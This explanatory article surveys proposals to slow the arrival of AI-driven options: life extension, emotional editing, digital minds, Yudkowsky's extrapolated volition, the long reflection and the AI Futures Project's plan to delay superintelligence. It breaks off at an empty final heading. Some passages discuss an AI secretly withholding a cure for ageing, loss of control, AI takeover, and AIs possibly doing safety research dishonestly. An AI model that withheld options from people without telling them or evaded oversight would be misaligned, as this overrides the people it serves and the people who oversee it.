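# Pacing the new options that advanced AI creates

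## What pacing new options means

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), pacing means deliberately limiting how fast transformative options become available. These options are new technologies or choices that could change how people live, what they are or what they value. Interest in pacing comes from the forecast that if AI systems take over most scientific research, a century's worth of inventions might arrive within a few years. Some writers doubt that people could judge inventions well at that speed. Others think that holding inventions back would do more harm than good, or that nobody could enforce the limits.

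### Three transformative options

Of the new options, cheap life extension is probably the easiest to want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes medical advances that would drastically lengthen healthy life among the benefits that AI-driven research could bring. The gain to each person is plain, but the effect on a society is harder to foresee. Legislators set pension ages and prison terms with a life of about eighty years in mind, and some dictatorships have ended only because the dictator died.

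Editing one's own emotions, such as by reducing jealousy, grief or doubt, raises a different difficulty, because it changes the person who will later judge whether the edit was a good choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who makes his beliefs much harder to change, never reverses the alteration, and does the same to his children. Similarly, someone who has removed her capacity for regret will report no regret, so her contentment afterwards is poor evidence that she chose well.

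Digital minds are AI systems or simulated people whose interests might count morally. Nobody yet knows which systems, if any, could be conscious, and companies may build vast numbers of them before anyone finds out. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what death would mean for a being that can branch into several copies and be restored from a stored file. They also note that a rule of one vote per AI instance would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

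Some uses of these options would be irreversible, meaning that people could not restore the earlier state or would find it prohibitively difficult to do so. The extreme case is lock-in, where nobody can change a set of values or institutions any longer. A ruler who had an obedient automated army and would not die of old age would come close to it.

### Why speed matters

People seldom settle by argument alone whether a new thing is good. Some take it up while others watch. Harms appear, often late, and critics and defenders argue over the causes. Customs and laws change, and people correct some of their mistakes. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo distinguish two parts of this process: learning by doing, or finding out about a technology by using it more widely, and learning by waiting, or finding out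 as time passes without expanding its use. Wider use cannot always replace waiting, because some side effects become visible only after many years. If a treatment harms people forty years after they take it, giving it to a billion people will not reveal the harm within four years.

An AI that speeds up research shortens the time between new options, but it does much less to shorten the years people need to live with an option and argue about it. Suppose a society debated a question for ten years while technology moved at its ordinary speed. At ten times that speed, the same inventions would arrive in one year, so the society would have one year to debate the question before circumstances changed as much as they used to in ten.

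People could still insist on taking the full ten years, but then more options would be under discussion at once. Suppose a transformative option arrives every five years and takes ten years to judge, so that two are under discussion at any moment. If options arrive ten times as fast, there is a new one every six months and twenty are under discussion at once. These figures are invented, but the proportion holds for any others. With a tenfold acceleration, people would have either a tenth of the time for each question or ten times as many questions open at once.

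A mild form of this mismatch is already called the "pacing problem", a term that *The Moral Check* (2026) traces to work by Collingridge in 1980 and by Marchant and colleagues in 2011. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it for digital technologies that develop faster than the regulation and social norms meant to govern them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into force. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, so these thresholds may measure the wrong thing.

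Adoption has also been quick. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) cites evidence that generative AI spread through workplaces and institutions faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did. In the interviews behind *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), participants often described trouble keeping up with AI, more so than in 2021. Some could follow their own subfield but found it much harder to follow several at once. Younger participants noticed the same speed but were more excited than worried. This shows that the institutions and specialists who would have to judge AI were already stretched before any acceleration on the scale that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, though it doesn't show that people are judging AI badly.

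### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In that decade, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

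If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. Problems arise because some things don't speed up, chiefly human thought and conversation. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology changes exactly as much as it did over the last century, but every person is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of an ordinary waking day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times the speed, those 15 days would contain about five months of technological change.

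MacAskill and Moorhouse base this expectation on growth in the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. For AI, they multiply two annual trends, a roughly 2.5-fold increase in the computing power available to run models and a roughly tenfold fall in the cost of running a model of given ability. Together these let the "population" of AI researchers grow 25-fold each year. This growth hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, but it dominates total research effort once AI matches the whole human effort.

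Progress grows more slowly than the number of researchers, because easy discoveries are made first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Allowing for both, the authors calculate that producing a century's progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, close to one doubling a year. Laboratory work and equipment would lag behind the thinking, so they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to leave a margin. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it reaches the human level. That is roughly ten million-fold over the decade, about a thousand times the raised requirement.

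The margin is wide, but it depends on a formula from growth economics. That field's data come from a world where research effort grew by a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed it growing ten million-fold. The authors concede that clinical trials are hard to speed up, that returns to scaling may fall, and that an explosion of AI capability may not happen this century. They still think a century of progress in a decade is "more likely than not", even with physical bottlenecks, if developers keep scaling and nobody agrees to slow down.

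Their average also hides differences that matter for pacing. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and fields that can rely on simulation, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. Life extension needs trials on living bodies, so it might come later than the average suggests. Digital minds are largely software, so they could come early. The authors expect technology for shaping preferences to arrive late. A society might therefore have very little warning before it faces the question of digital minds, but more time to think about emotional editing.

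MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important developments of such a period "grand challenges", meaning those whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. This category is broader than transformative options because it includes new bioweapons and AI takeover, which most people would encounter only as threats, as well as things people might choose for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress. Their main conclusion is that people should prepare, and slowing down is one of their many suggestions.

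### How pacing would work

Staged introduction means first offering an option to a few users, or at small scale, and widening access only when specified conditions are met. Drug trials already work like this. For emotional editing, a regulator might admit a few hundred adult volunteers, follow them for five years, and let in more only if the volunteers, their families, and their doctors all thought the results were good. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a related policy mathematically, in which a regulator caps how much a technology may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

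A moratorium is an agreed ban on an activity, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. It suits cases where even a small first step could determine the outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without widespread approval. They reason that a settled star system looks easy to defend, so whoever arrived first might hold it indefinitely. Even a trial with one probe would therefore claim territory.

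A reversibility requirement permits an option only if people can later undo its effects. In the comments under *Devil's Offers*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, one reader proposed modeling changes to the self on a feature of Windows XP. When a user changed the screen resolution, Windows restored the old setting after some seconds unless the user confirmed the new one, in case the user could no longer see the screen. Another commenter thought such a timer would fail for changes to what a person ultimately wants. The altered person may be delighted with the change and confirm it.

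All three instruments can apply at two points. Pacing development means slowing the building of more capable AI, which also delays everything that such AI would invent. Pacing release means letting AI advance but limiting how fast its inventions reach users. The probe agreement paces release, and it appeals to MacAskill and Moorhouse partly because people could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to think through the question during the delay. Pacing development gives up or at least postpones some of that help, and it delays cures as well as weapons. But it does not depend on regulators spotting each dangerous invention in time, or on keeping finished inventions out of circulation.

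Slowing development need not mean stopping it, a distinction drawn in the title of the LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the acceleration sooner could lower its peak speed, because developers would have fewer easy software improvements left to make all at once. Development could also slow a great deal and still leave people with more new options than they have time to judge. For example, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the nonprofit AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. Under that plan, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write in their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, economic growth would still roughly double every year and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

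Most proposals leave the pacing to human institutions such as regulators, treaty bodies or companies acting together, but a superintelligent AI might do it instead, by declining to offer powers for which people are not ready. Yudkowsky recalls in *Devil's Offers* that he once wanted a benevolent superintelligence to offer people lots of options and do as they asked. He came to think this was a mistake, and he distinguishes giving someone a dangerous power from leaving them free to develop it. Pacing by an AI would avoid the delays of committees, but people would have to trust the AI's judgement of what they are ready for.

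### Where the positions part

Supporters of pacing by an AI hope that a well-designed system would choose well which options to withhold and for how long. Supporters of institutional delay want people to postpone irreversible choices. The most ambitious version would postpone them until after a "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values. Those who would slow AI itself often argue more simply that society needs time to adapt. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post backing a petition to pace frontier AI, asks for that time because rapid change would strain social institutions that are already fragile. Opponents answer that delay harms people, including those who die waiting for a treatment, and that a body able to withhold inventions would have dangerous power. Another group accepts pacing in principle but expects competition between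 companies and states to prevent it.

Some of this disagreement is about values, but a surprising amount is about how fast AI will progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that opponents of the petition want AI to go "fast", but the progress they picture is "not all that fast", though it is very quick by historical standards. Someone who expects a busy couple of decades and someone who expects a century of progress in one decade can both call themselves cautious and reach opposite conclusions about a moratorium.

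People would still disagree about pacing even if they shared a forecast. They differ over how much a society can learn by waiting that it couldn't learn faster by trying new options, and over how many of those options it could undo. They also disagree about whether a staged introduction would last long enough to reveal harms that emerge slowly, and whether a moratorium would hold once breaking it became profitable. The answers can vary by option. For example, a pill that people can stop taking calls for less caution than a new kind of mind, which its makers might have no right to switch off.

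## Proposals for an AI that holds options back

An AI that paced new options would need a way to decide which ones to hold back. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave an early and detailed account of how such an AI might decide. His main question was what people should tell a superintelligence to do, assuming they had already solved the technical problem of making it obey, but several of his answers would limit what the AI offers and how soon.

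### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions, rather than follow a fixed list of moral principles written by its programmers. The programmers might be wrong, and everyone after them would have to live with the mistake. For example, suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Extrapolating his "volition" means predicting what he would choose if he knew better, which is box B.

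The AI would ask what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". As an example of the third condition, Fred may want to kill a man he hates while believing that hatred never justifies killing. If he would disown the plan once his hatred faded, his volition does not include it. Growing up together matters because people form their views with others, so the AI should not predict what each would conclude alone.

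The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people share them and few strongly oppose them. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and settled preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 per cent.

Yudkowsky used three measures to judge how far to rely on a prediction of this kind. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only that someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the person would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would first need long education and argument,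 and at long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread, muddle and distance could all be large for the emotional editing described earlier. A woman thinking of removing her jealousy might decide either way (spread), regret either choice (muddle), or approve of the removal only after changes in herself that she could not now understand (distance).

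### When the AI should wait

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open and wait when humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made. If it predicts that people might equally well embrace or reject emotional editing after fifty years of argument, it should not decide for them. But this principle doesn't determine whether the AI should release the technique. Releasing it would lead some people to make changes they never reverse, while withholding it would deny people experience that might help them decide. Withholding keeps more futures available in this case only because the edits are hard to undo.

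Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require far more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it. Spread, muddle and distance should therefore weaken the case for causing something much faster than the case for preventing it.

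The agreement required also depends on how much of the possible future a decision would rule out. An AI working this way would need wide agreement to steer humanity into one narrow outcome, but little to rule one out. It would be slow to hand out transformative options. It would also hesitate to ban a whole field of technology, because that would remove a large part of the possible future.

Yudkowsky had doubts about this second rule before he published the paper. He kept the passage but added that he now saw the rule as one humanity might choose for itself later, and that it belonged in the AI's starting instructions only if it would not interfere with better ones. If every large change needed near-unanimity, people might never agree to drop the requirement, so a rule meant to prevent irreversible steps could itself be irreversible. He raised no such doubt about the instruction to leave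 options open, and he repeated it in his answers to readers' questions.

Yudkowsky guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from the AI and would not want it to decide their future. It might set a few background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, and otherwise leave individual lives alone. This would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and people would vote directly once their decisions matched their volitions well enough. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. His one piece of advice to humanity after superintelligence arrives was "Take it sloooow", but he gave no timetable.

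### How fast life should improve

Yudkowsky returned to the question of pace in 2008 and 2009, in a series of blog posts about what would make life worth living once technology could supply nearly anything, a subject he called fun theory. *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) summarises the series. He argued that people should get smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb the new intelligence. Each person's life should keep getting better, which rules out freezing technology for good. People should try changing their surroundings before changing their minds, and should prefer small mental changes to large ones. Life extension would therefore come well before emotional editing.

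None of this gives a number for the pace of new options, because the limit is how quickly a person can absorb a change. Nobody knows how to measure that, and it probably differs a great deal between people.

*Harmful Options* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that an option can do harm even when nobody takes it, which would give an AI a reason to withhold options that people are free to refuse. An ideal reasoner never loses by gaining a choice, but real people spend effort on every alternative and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. A diner who picks one of fourteen desserts, for example, gives up the other thirteen. Similarly, a player may enjoy a video game less if a corridor that bypasses every enemy is always in sight, even if the player never uses it.

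The dessert argument relies on psychology that may be wrong. One reader linked to research, publicised by the economist Tyler Cowen, that found that larger menus had no significant effect on satisfaction. The corridor example doesn't depend on that psychology, but it concerns games, whose whole point is the challenge, so it gives little reason to withhold a medicine.

Yudkowsky suggested putting dangerous options behind "correspondingly difficult locks". By the time someone can build a gun unaided, she knows what happens when she fires it. Similarly, an AI might decline to perform an emotional edit but not stop a person who has learned enough neuroscience to do it herself. The pace would then depend on how fast people learn, and the AI would not have to choose when each option becomes available. The weakness is that skill does not guarantee wisdom, since a neuroscientist might know exactly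 how to remove her own doubts and still be wrong to do it.

*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) discusses how much an AI should do for people. In its example, an AI predicts that a man will earn $999,750 by his own efforts, and gives him $250 because it wants him to have at least a million. On one view he made 99.975 per cent of the money himself, but on another his efforts made no difference, because the AI would have given him the full million if he had done nothing. If the AI had instead given him a million at the start, whatever he was going to do, it would have helped him more and controlled him less, because every dollar he earned would have added to the total.

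Yudkowsky concluded that an AI might best help by giving people a world with better rules, then keeping those rules stable and not intervening in individual cases. People could then learn the rules and plan around them, as they design aircraft around gravity, instead of asking the AI for exceptions.

This fits badly with an AI that releases each option when it judges people ready, since such an AI would keep watching humanity and adjusting its help indefinitely. The AI could avoid that by announcing a fixed rule, such as that it will never alter anyone's deepest values on request. But a fixed rule cannot change when an option turns out to be safer or more dangerous than expected, and adjusting to evidence is much of the reason for pacing.

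### A nanny, and the caution of current models

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a different kind of restraint in a 2012 article asking whether humanity should build a "global AI nanny". This would be an AI only somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and control over large numbers of robots. It would delay superintelligence until people understood it better, whereas Yudkowsky would use a superintelligence at once to find out what people want. The nanny's builders would program it to resist rapid increases in its own intelligence and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. That deadline would prevent permanent rule only if the nanny did step down.

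Developers ask far less of today's systems. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants them to behave and calls for special caution before destructive or irreversible actions. That caution applies to the model's own actions during a task. A model that checks with a person before deleting a database can still help design one new drug after another without considering whether society has had time to absorb the last one. If Claude did refuse on those grounds, its users could switch to another company's model. To pace a society's options, an AI would have to consider the combined effect of many inventions and have some influence over what everyone else releases.

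### A cure for ageing

Suppose an AI has worked out a safe treatment that stops ageing and could publish it today. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky gave ageing and death as an example of a background rule of the present world that was the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer. Most people's wish not to grow frail and die is also at short distance, since they would recognise it as theirs without years of education. He expected extrapolated wishes to agree most where the need was most obvious.

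People might disagree for much longer about an anti-aging treatment's effects on society, such as rulers who never die of old age. Someone who regrets the treatment could presumably stop taking it, but subjects could not make a dictator give it up.

The rule about preventing and acting gives different answers here, depending on whether one treats ageing as the normal background or as the harm. Publishing the cure is an action, so it needs wide agreement. But each death from ageing is also an event that the AI could prevent, and prevention needs much less agreement.

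Fun theory gives little support for holding the cure back. In a dialogue in *Free to Optimize*, the speaker who most wants to live by his own efforts says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI succeeded. Putting options behind difficult locks makes sense for pleasures and self-alterations, where part of the value is in how a person reaches them. Goertzel's AI nanny would also favour releasing the cure, because its goals include helping to abolish disease and involuntary death.

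So these proposals, though generally cautious, mostly point towards releasing the cure. The AI could then deal with the side effects separately, for example by helping countries to write term limits. Withholding the cure would make sense if the AI confidently predicted that release would lead to lock-in and that only delay would prevent this. But people might have no way to check such a prediction. Yudkowsky guessed that people would be hurt if the AI argued with them or even showed its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. If the AI withheld the cure and stayed silent for this reason, patients could die of old age without learning that a cure existed.

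### Paternalism and power

The secrecy makes the charge of paternalism more serious. Yudkowsky largely accepted that charge between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, "that settles it", because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He thought a superintelligence called for different precautions. He saw little moral difference between a superintelligence shooting Fred and granting a wish it knew would kill him, even after Fred had angrily told it to stop warning him.

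In the comments under *Harmful Options*, one reader asked whom people should trust to remove their choices, and whether anyone may do so without that trust. Another replied that adults can rarely justify removing other adults' choices, but that parents can justify removing their children's. Parents know far more than their children and have strong motives to care for them, and humans have long experience with this arrangement. A well-designed AI might meet the first two conditions but could not meet the third, and that commenter warned against reading the comparison as a metaphor for AI.

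A superintelligence's claim to overrule people is strongest on matters of fact, such as which box holds the diamond, and much weaker when people understand the facts and simply want different things. Alicorn, a LessWrong writer, made a complaint of the second kind in the discussion of *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012). She did not want to stop others from living by their own strength, but she did not find the ideal appealing and objected to enforcing it.

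One reply is Yudkowsky's distinction between withholding a dangerous power and stopping people from developing it. This distinction matters less the further the AI's abilities exceed people's. If people would need a century to find the ageing cure themselves, an AI's refusal to share it would have almost the same effect on everyone now alive as a ban.

Readers of the 2004 paper also worried that collective extrapolation could let a majority impose its wishes on people who reject them. Yudkowsky conceded that it could, and that a selfish 80 per cent might even vote to exclude the other 20. He still preferred to start with a collective procedure because it could later hand power to individuals, whereas a system that began with separate individual wishes could not revise its own ground rules.

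As a check, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the AI off, but not steer it. Both checks end once the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion. As protection after that, the AI would stop or replace itself if humanity's extrapolated wishes called for it. But if the AI has extrapolated those wishes wrongly, it will also be wrong about whether people want it to stop.

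Even an honest Last Judge might refuse a good future. Yudkowsky pointed out that much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, including things later generations count as progress. A judge shown a world without ageing might reject it merely because it was strange.

### Whose pace, and who builds the AI

Any choice of pace favours some people over others. Someone of eighty loses more from a ten-year delay to the ageing cure than someone of twenty, and a person who fears lock-in will accept more delay than one who doesn't. Yudkowsky proposed deciding such questions by humanity's extrapolated wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry in an online reference work, adds that the AI should leave matters alone where those wishes don't agree. For example, it should protect everyone from being killed by a hostile AI but let people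 choose their own pizza toppings.

An AI could let each person set their own pace for pizza, and perhaps for some medical treatments, but not for digital minds, because everyone would share a world with them. If half of humanity wants to create digital minds now and the other half wants to wait fifty years, the AI cannot give each half its own pace. If it does nothing, the half that wants to go ahead gets its way.

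Combining conflicting wishes also raises a technical problem, which Yudkowsky described in a 2023 note he added to the entry, crediting Thomas Cederborg. In one method, based on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, everyone's representatives bargain, and a randomly chosen person decides alone if the talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, the other 99 per cent would choose heaven, and the hell would be 100 times as bad as the heaven would be good. If the talks fail, the expected result for the majority is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. The majority would therefore do better to give up everything in return for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot this flaw was not smart enough to build such a system, and that this might include him.

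His conclusion is about that bargaining rule, and a better one might avoid the problem. Still, the mistake would have been catastrophic, and it was in a part of the design that looks like ordinary fairness.

All these proposals depend on solving alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Arbital's entry on extrapolated volition advises against making it the goal of a first superhuman AI. The mission is open-ended, which makes mistakes harder to contain, and even a phrase like "know more" is difficult to define. The AI would have to be good at understanding what its makers meant before they could sensibly ask it to extrapolate anyone's wishes. The entry recommends starting with an AI that performs limited tasks and helps humanity out of immediate danger. Extrapolated volition might then be a suitable goal for a second AI.

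An AI of this kind would therefore arrive too late to pace the first new options. If AI research brings a century of progress in a decade, much of it, perhaps including digital minds, could come before anyone has an AI they would trust to hold options back. Until then, people would have to set the limits themselves.

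## Proposals to delay irreversible choices until society has reflected

If people have to set the limits themselves, they must decide which choices to put off and until when. The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the most ambitious answers in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what it values, and only then make choices it cannot take back. The AI Futures Project has a more detailed plan for a shorter delay, putting off superintelligence by ten years.

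### The long reflection

Ord asks readers to think of humanity as one agent and consider what everyone would do if they could coordinate and cared about the long term. Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes the main passage at length before attacking it. Ord calls the first stage "existential security", when the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. People usually manage risk by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Ord therefore wants institutions that can foresee such dangers and act on them, often in many countries at once.

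In the long reflection, which comes next, Ord doesn't expect people to answer every moral question, but he wants them to be confident in the "broad shape" of what they are aiming at before each step that could lock in much of the future. He compares these first two stages to designing a constitution for humanity.

William MacAskill described the idea in similar terms in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a 2018 interview, he said the period might last a million years, since humanity has plenty of time. Ord wrote of centuries or more. A Global Priorities Institute research agenda, which Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands because nobody knows how long it takes to settle moral questions.

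Settling space is the usual example of a choice that should wait. MacAskill recommends delaying decisions about it in a later Forethought essay, *How to Make the Future Better*. The first country or company to seize the Solar System's unowned resources could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority, perhaps with a billion times as much energy as before. Ord's examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt many different new biological forms. Creating digital minds at scale and setting up permanent world institutions would also wait. MacAskill wants any new arrangements for global governance to be explicitly temporary.

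Most of daily life could continue, including medicine, trade, art and ordinary politics. It is harder to say whether life extension and cognitive enhancement should wait. A reader commenting on Hanson's post suggested that people first aim to live 10,000 years, and use that time to decide whether they want to live a million. In its description, the Global Priorities Institute says people might reflect with the help of "improved cognitive ability", but Ord lists genetic improvement among the things that may need to wait. If people enhanced their minds before reflecting, everyone judging the next enhancement would already have accepted one.

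### The argument for waiting

The argument for delay starts from the possibility that people's present values are badly mistaken. Many societies once accepted slavery as normal, and nobody can be sure that their own society isn't making a similar error. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still accept this premise, because she may expect to reject some of her current values after more thought and experience.

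Some choices would also make a mistake permanent. An ageless dictator with an automated army could lock in his rule. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill warns that even democracies could well become autocratic once human labour no longer matters to their economies or armies. He therefore wants to prevent any one country from dominating the rest, perhaps by having countries develop advanced AI together or by giving democracies other than the United States a larger part in making chips.

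It is less clear that extra time would improve people's judgement. Stocker doubts that anyone could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum". *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress would make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. Another of Hanson's readers feared that the ideas that spread best would win, whether or not they were good. The great moral changes of recent centuries happened alongside changes in technology, trade and cities, so they don't show what people would learn if they kept everything else the same.

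The last premise is that the delay would be short compared with the future at stake. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up 0.001 per cent of that time, and would be worthwhile if it made the rest even slightly better. This argument assumes that a year in the distant future matters as much as a year now, and anyone who died waiting for a treatment would not share in the benefit.

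The calculation also depends on the reflection ending. If there were a 1 per cent chance that it never ended, and a society stuck in it missed everything that was supposed to follow, the expected loss would be 1 per cent of the future, a thousand times the loss from the delay itself. The true loss could be smaller, because a society that reflected forever might still be pleasant, but whether people could end the reflection matters much more than how long it lasts.

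### Hanson's objection

Hanson, an economist, doubts that societies could delay irreversible choices until they have reflected. He argues that societies ordinarily change through many people's small choices that push in the same direction, and that within a few decades the results are enormously expensive to undo. Nobody voted to build suburbs around the car, for example, but reversing that now would mean rebuilding them. Hanson argues that preventing this sort of change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and that such coordination would deserve to be called "world government".

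This government might never give up power. People who grew up in a static world of moral discussion would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about his own rule that an AI should need wide agreement before acting. In Hanson's version, lock-in can happen without a dictator because the reflecting society makes its own caution permanent.

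Stocker adds that many people and groups would have to give up short-term gains, and that only authoritarian institutions could make them do it. He also asks whether humanity could eliminate existential risks without making irreversible decisions. If it couldn't, people would have to make some of the most important choices before the reflection started.

Ord anticipated part of this criticism. He warned that a world government with a single point of control might increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. He guessed that humanity could get by with the "bare minimum" of binding rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson replies, in effect, that those rules might be enough for safety but would be far too weak to hold back irreversible change.

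How much control a long reflection would require depends on what it forbids. Ord writes about bold actions, such as launching a fleet to settle other stars. An authority could watch the launch sites and leave most people alone. Hanson thinks the period would have to prevent gradual change too, which would mean interfering in almost everything. Forbidding only bold actions would not require the world government he describes, but gradual change could still close off options while people reflected. Suppose each generation of parents edits its children to be slightly more obedient than the last. No single edit would be a bold action, but after ten generations there might be nobody left who wanted to stop.

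MacAskill accepts that a society could not keep every option open while it reflects. In *What We Owe the Future*, he describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. For example, a society might protect free debate so firmly that even a large majority could not vote to end it. This would leave later generations far more freedom than a ban on change would. But people would still be adopting a permanent rule before they had finished reflecting, and the rule could be wrong.

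A forum post, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, gives a different reply, arguing that the dispute is really about values. According to the post, Hanson has no strong wish for a future that is good by present human standards, so he sees the side effects of reflection and little of the benefit. This may explain his lack of enthusiasm, but it doesn't answer his argument, because someone who does care about present human values has even more reason to fear a regime that nobody can end.

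Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to give especially important decisions more thought. The AI Futures Project's plan is closer to this than to the long reflection.

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a detailed story about how the world might handle superintelligence well. It recommends the policy in the story, called Plan A. It does not predict that governments will adopt the plan, but it does try to predict what would happen if they did. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in.

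The proposal is based on the fear that a race would end in one of two ways. Humans might lose control of their AI systems. Or companies might align them, but a handful of people, or even one person, might then control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months and could use it to take over. This second outcome would be lock-in even though alignment had succeeded. The added years are meant to prevent both outcomes by giving researchers time to solve alignment and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

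The delay begins with a deal between the United States and China in 2029. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text but is not a listed author, explains how the two governments would enforce the deal. They would control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides could inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. Companies would also publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios that this means everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI.

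A summary in Japanese, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, gives the timetable:

| Years | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China pause the development of new models. Existing models keep running. |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development. |
| 2030–2035 | AI advances in stages, up to the level of top human experts. By 2035 AI does about 85 per cent of all work. |
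| 2035–2039 | The limit on AI's abilities stays where it is while researchers work on alignment. |
| From 2040 | If AI has proved safe, governments relax the rules and development continues to superintelligence. |

The pause from 2035 comes when AIs reach top human ability because, Alexander argues, people could keep such AIs inside secure data centres even if they were not trustworthy, but could not do the same with a superintelligence. These AIs could then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. If he is right, the delay would produce far more safety research than ten ordinary years. But people would first have to find out whether the AIs were doing that research honestly, which Alexander treats as one of the early problems to solve.

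People would also use the time to debate what values AI should have. They might want it to obey governments, follow the general will of humanity, or look for moral truths on its own. This debate is the part of Plan A most like the long reflection, though it would last only about a decade. Alexander doesn't expect agreement. He thinks each country would probably give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs would bargain over any conflicts.

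Plan A would do much less to pace other transformative options. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and Alexander hopes for a cure for cancer by 2035. The plan would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that every party could monitor, partly so nobody could turn the technology behind that cure into a weapon. Monitoring for weapons would not give people more time to think about emotional editing. The plan would also deploy millions or billions of AIs as capable as human geniuses in the 2030s. If any of them were conscious, humanity would have created digital minds at scale, one of the choices the long reflection is supposed to postpone.

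### How long a delay could last

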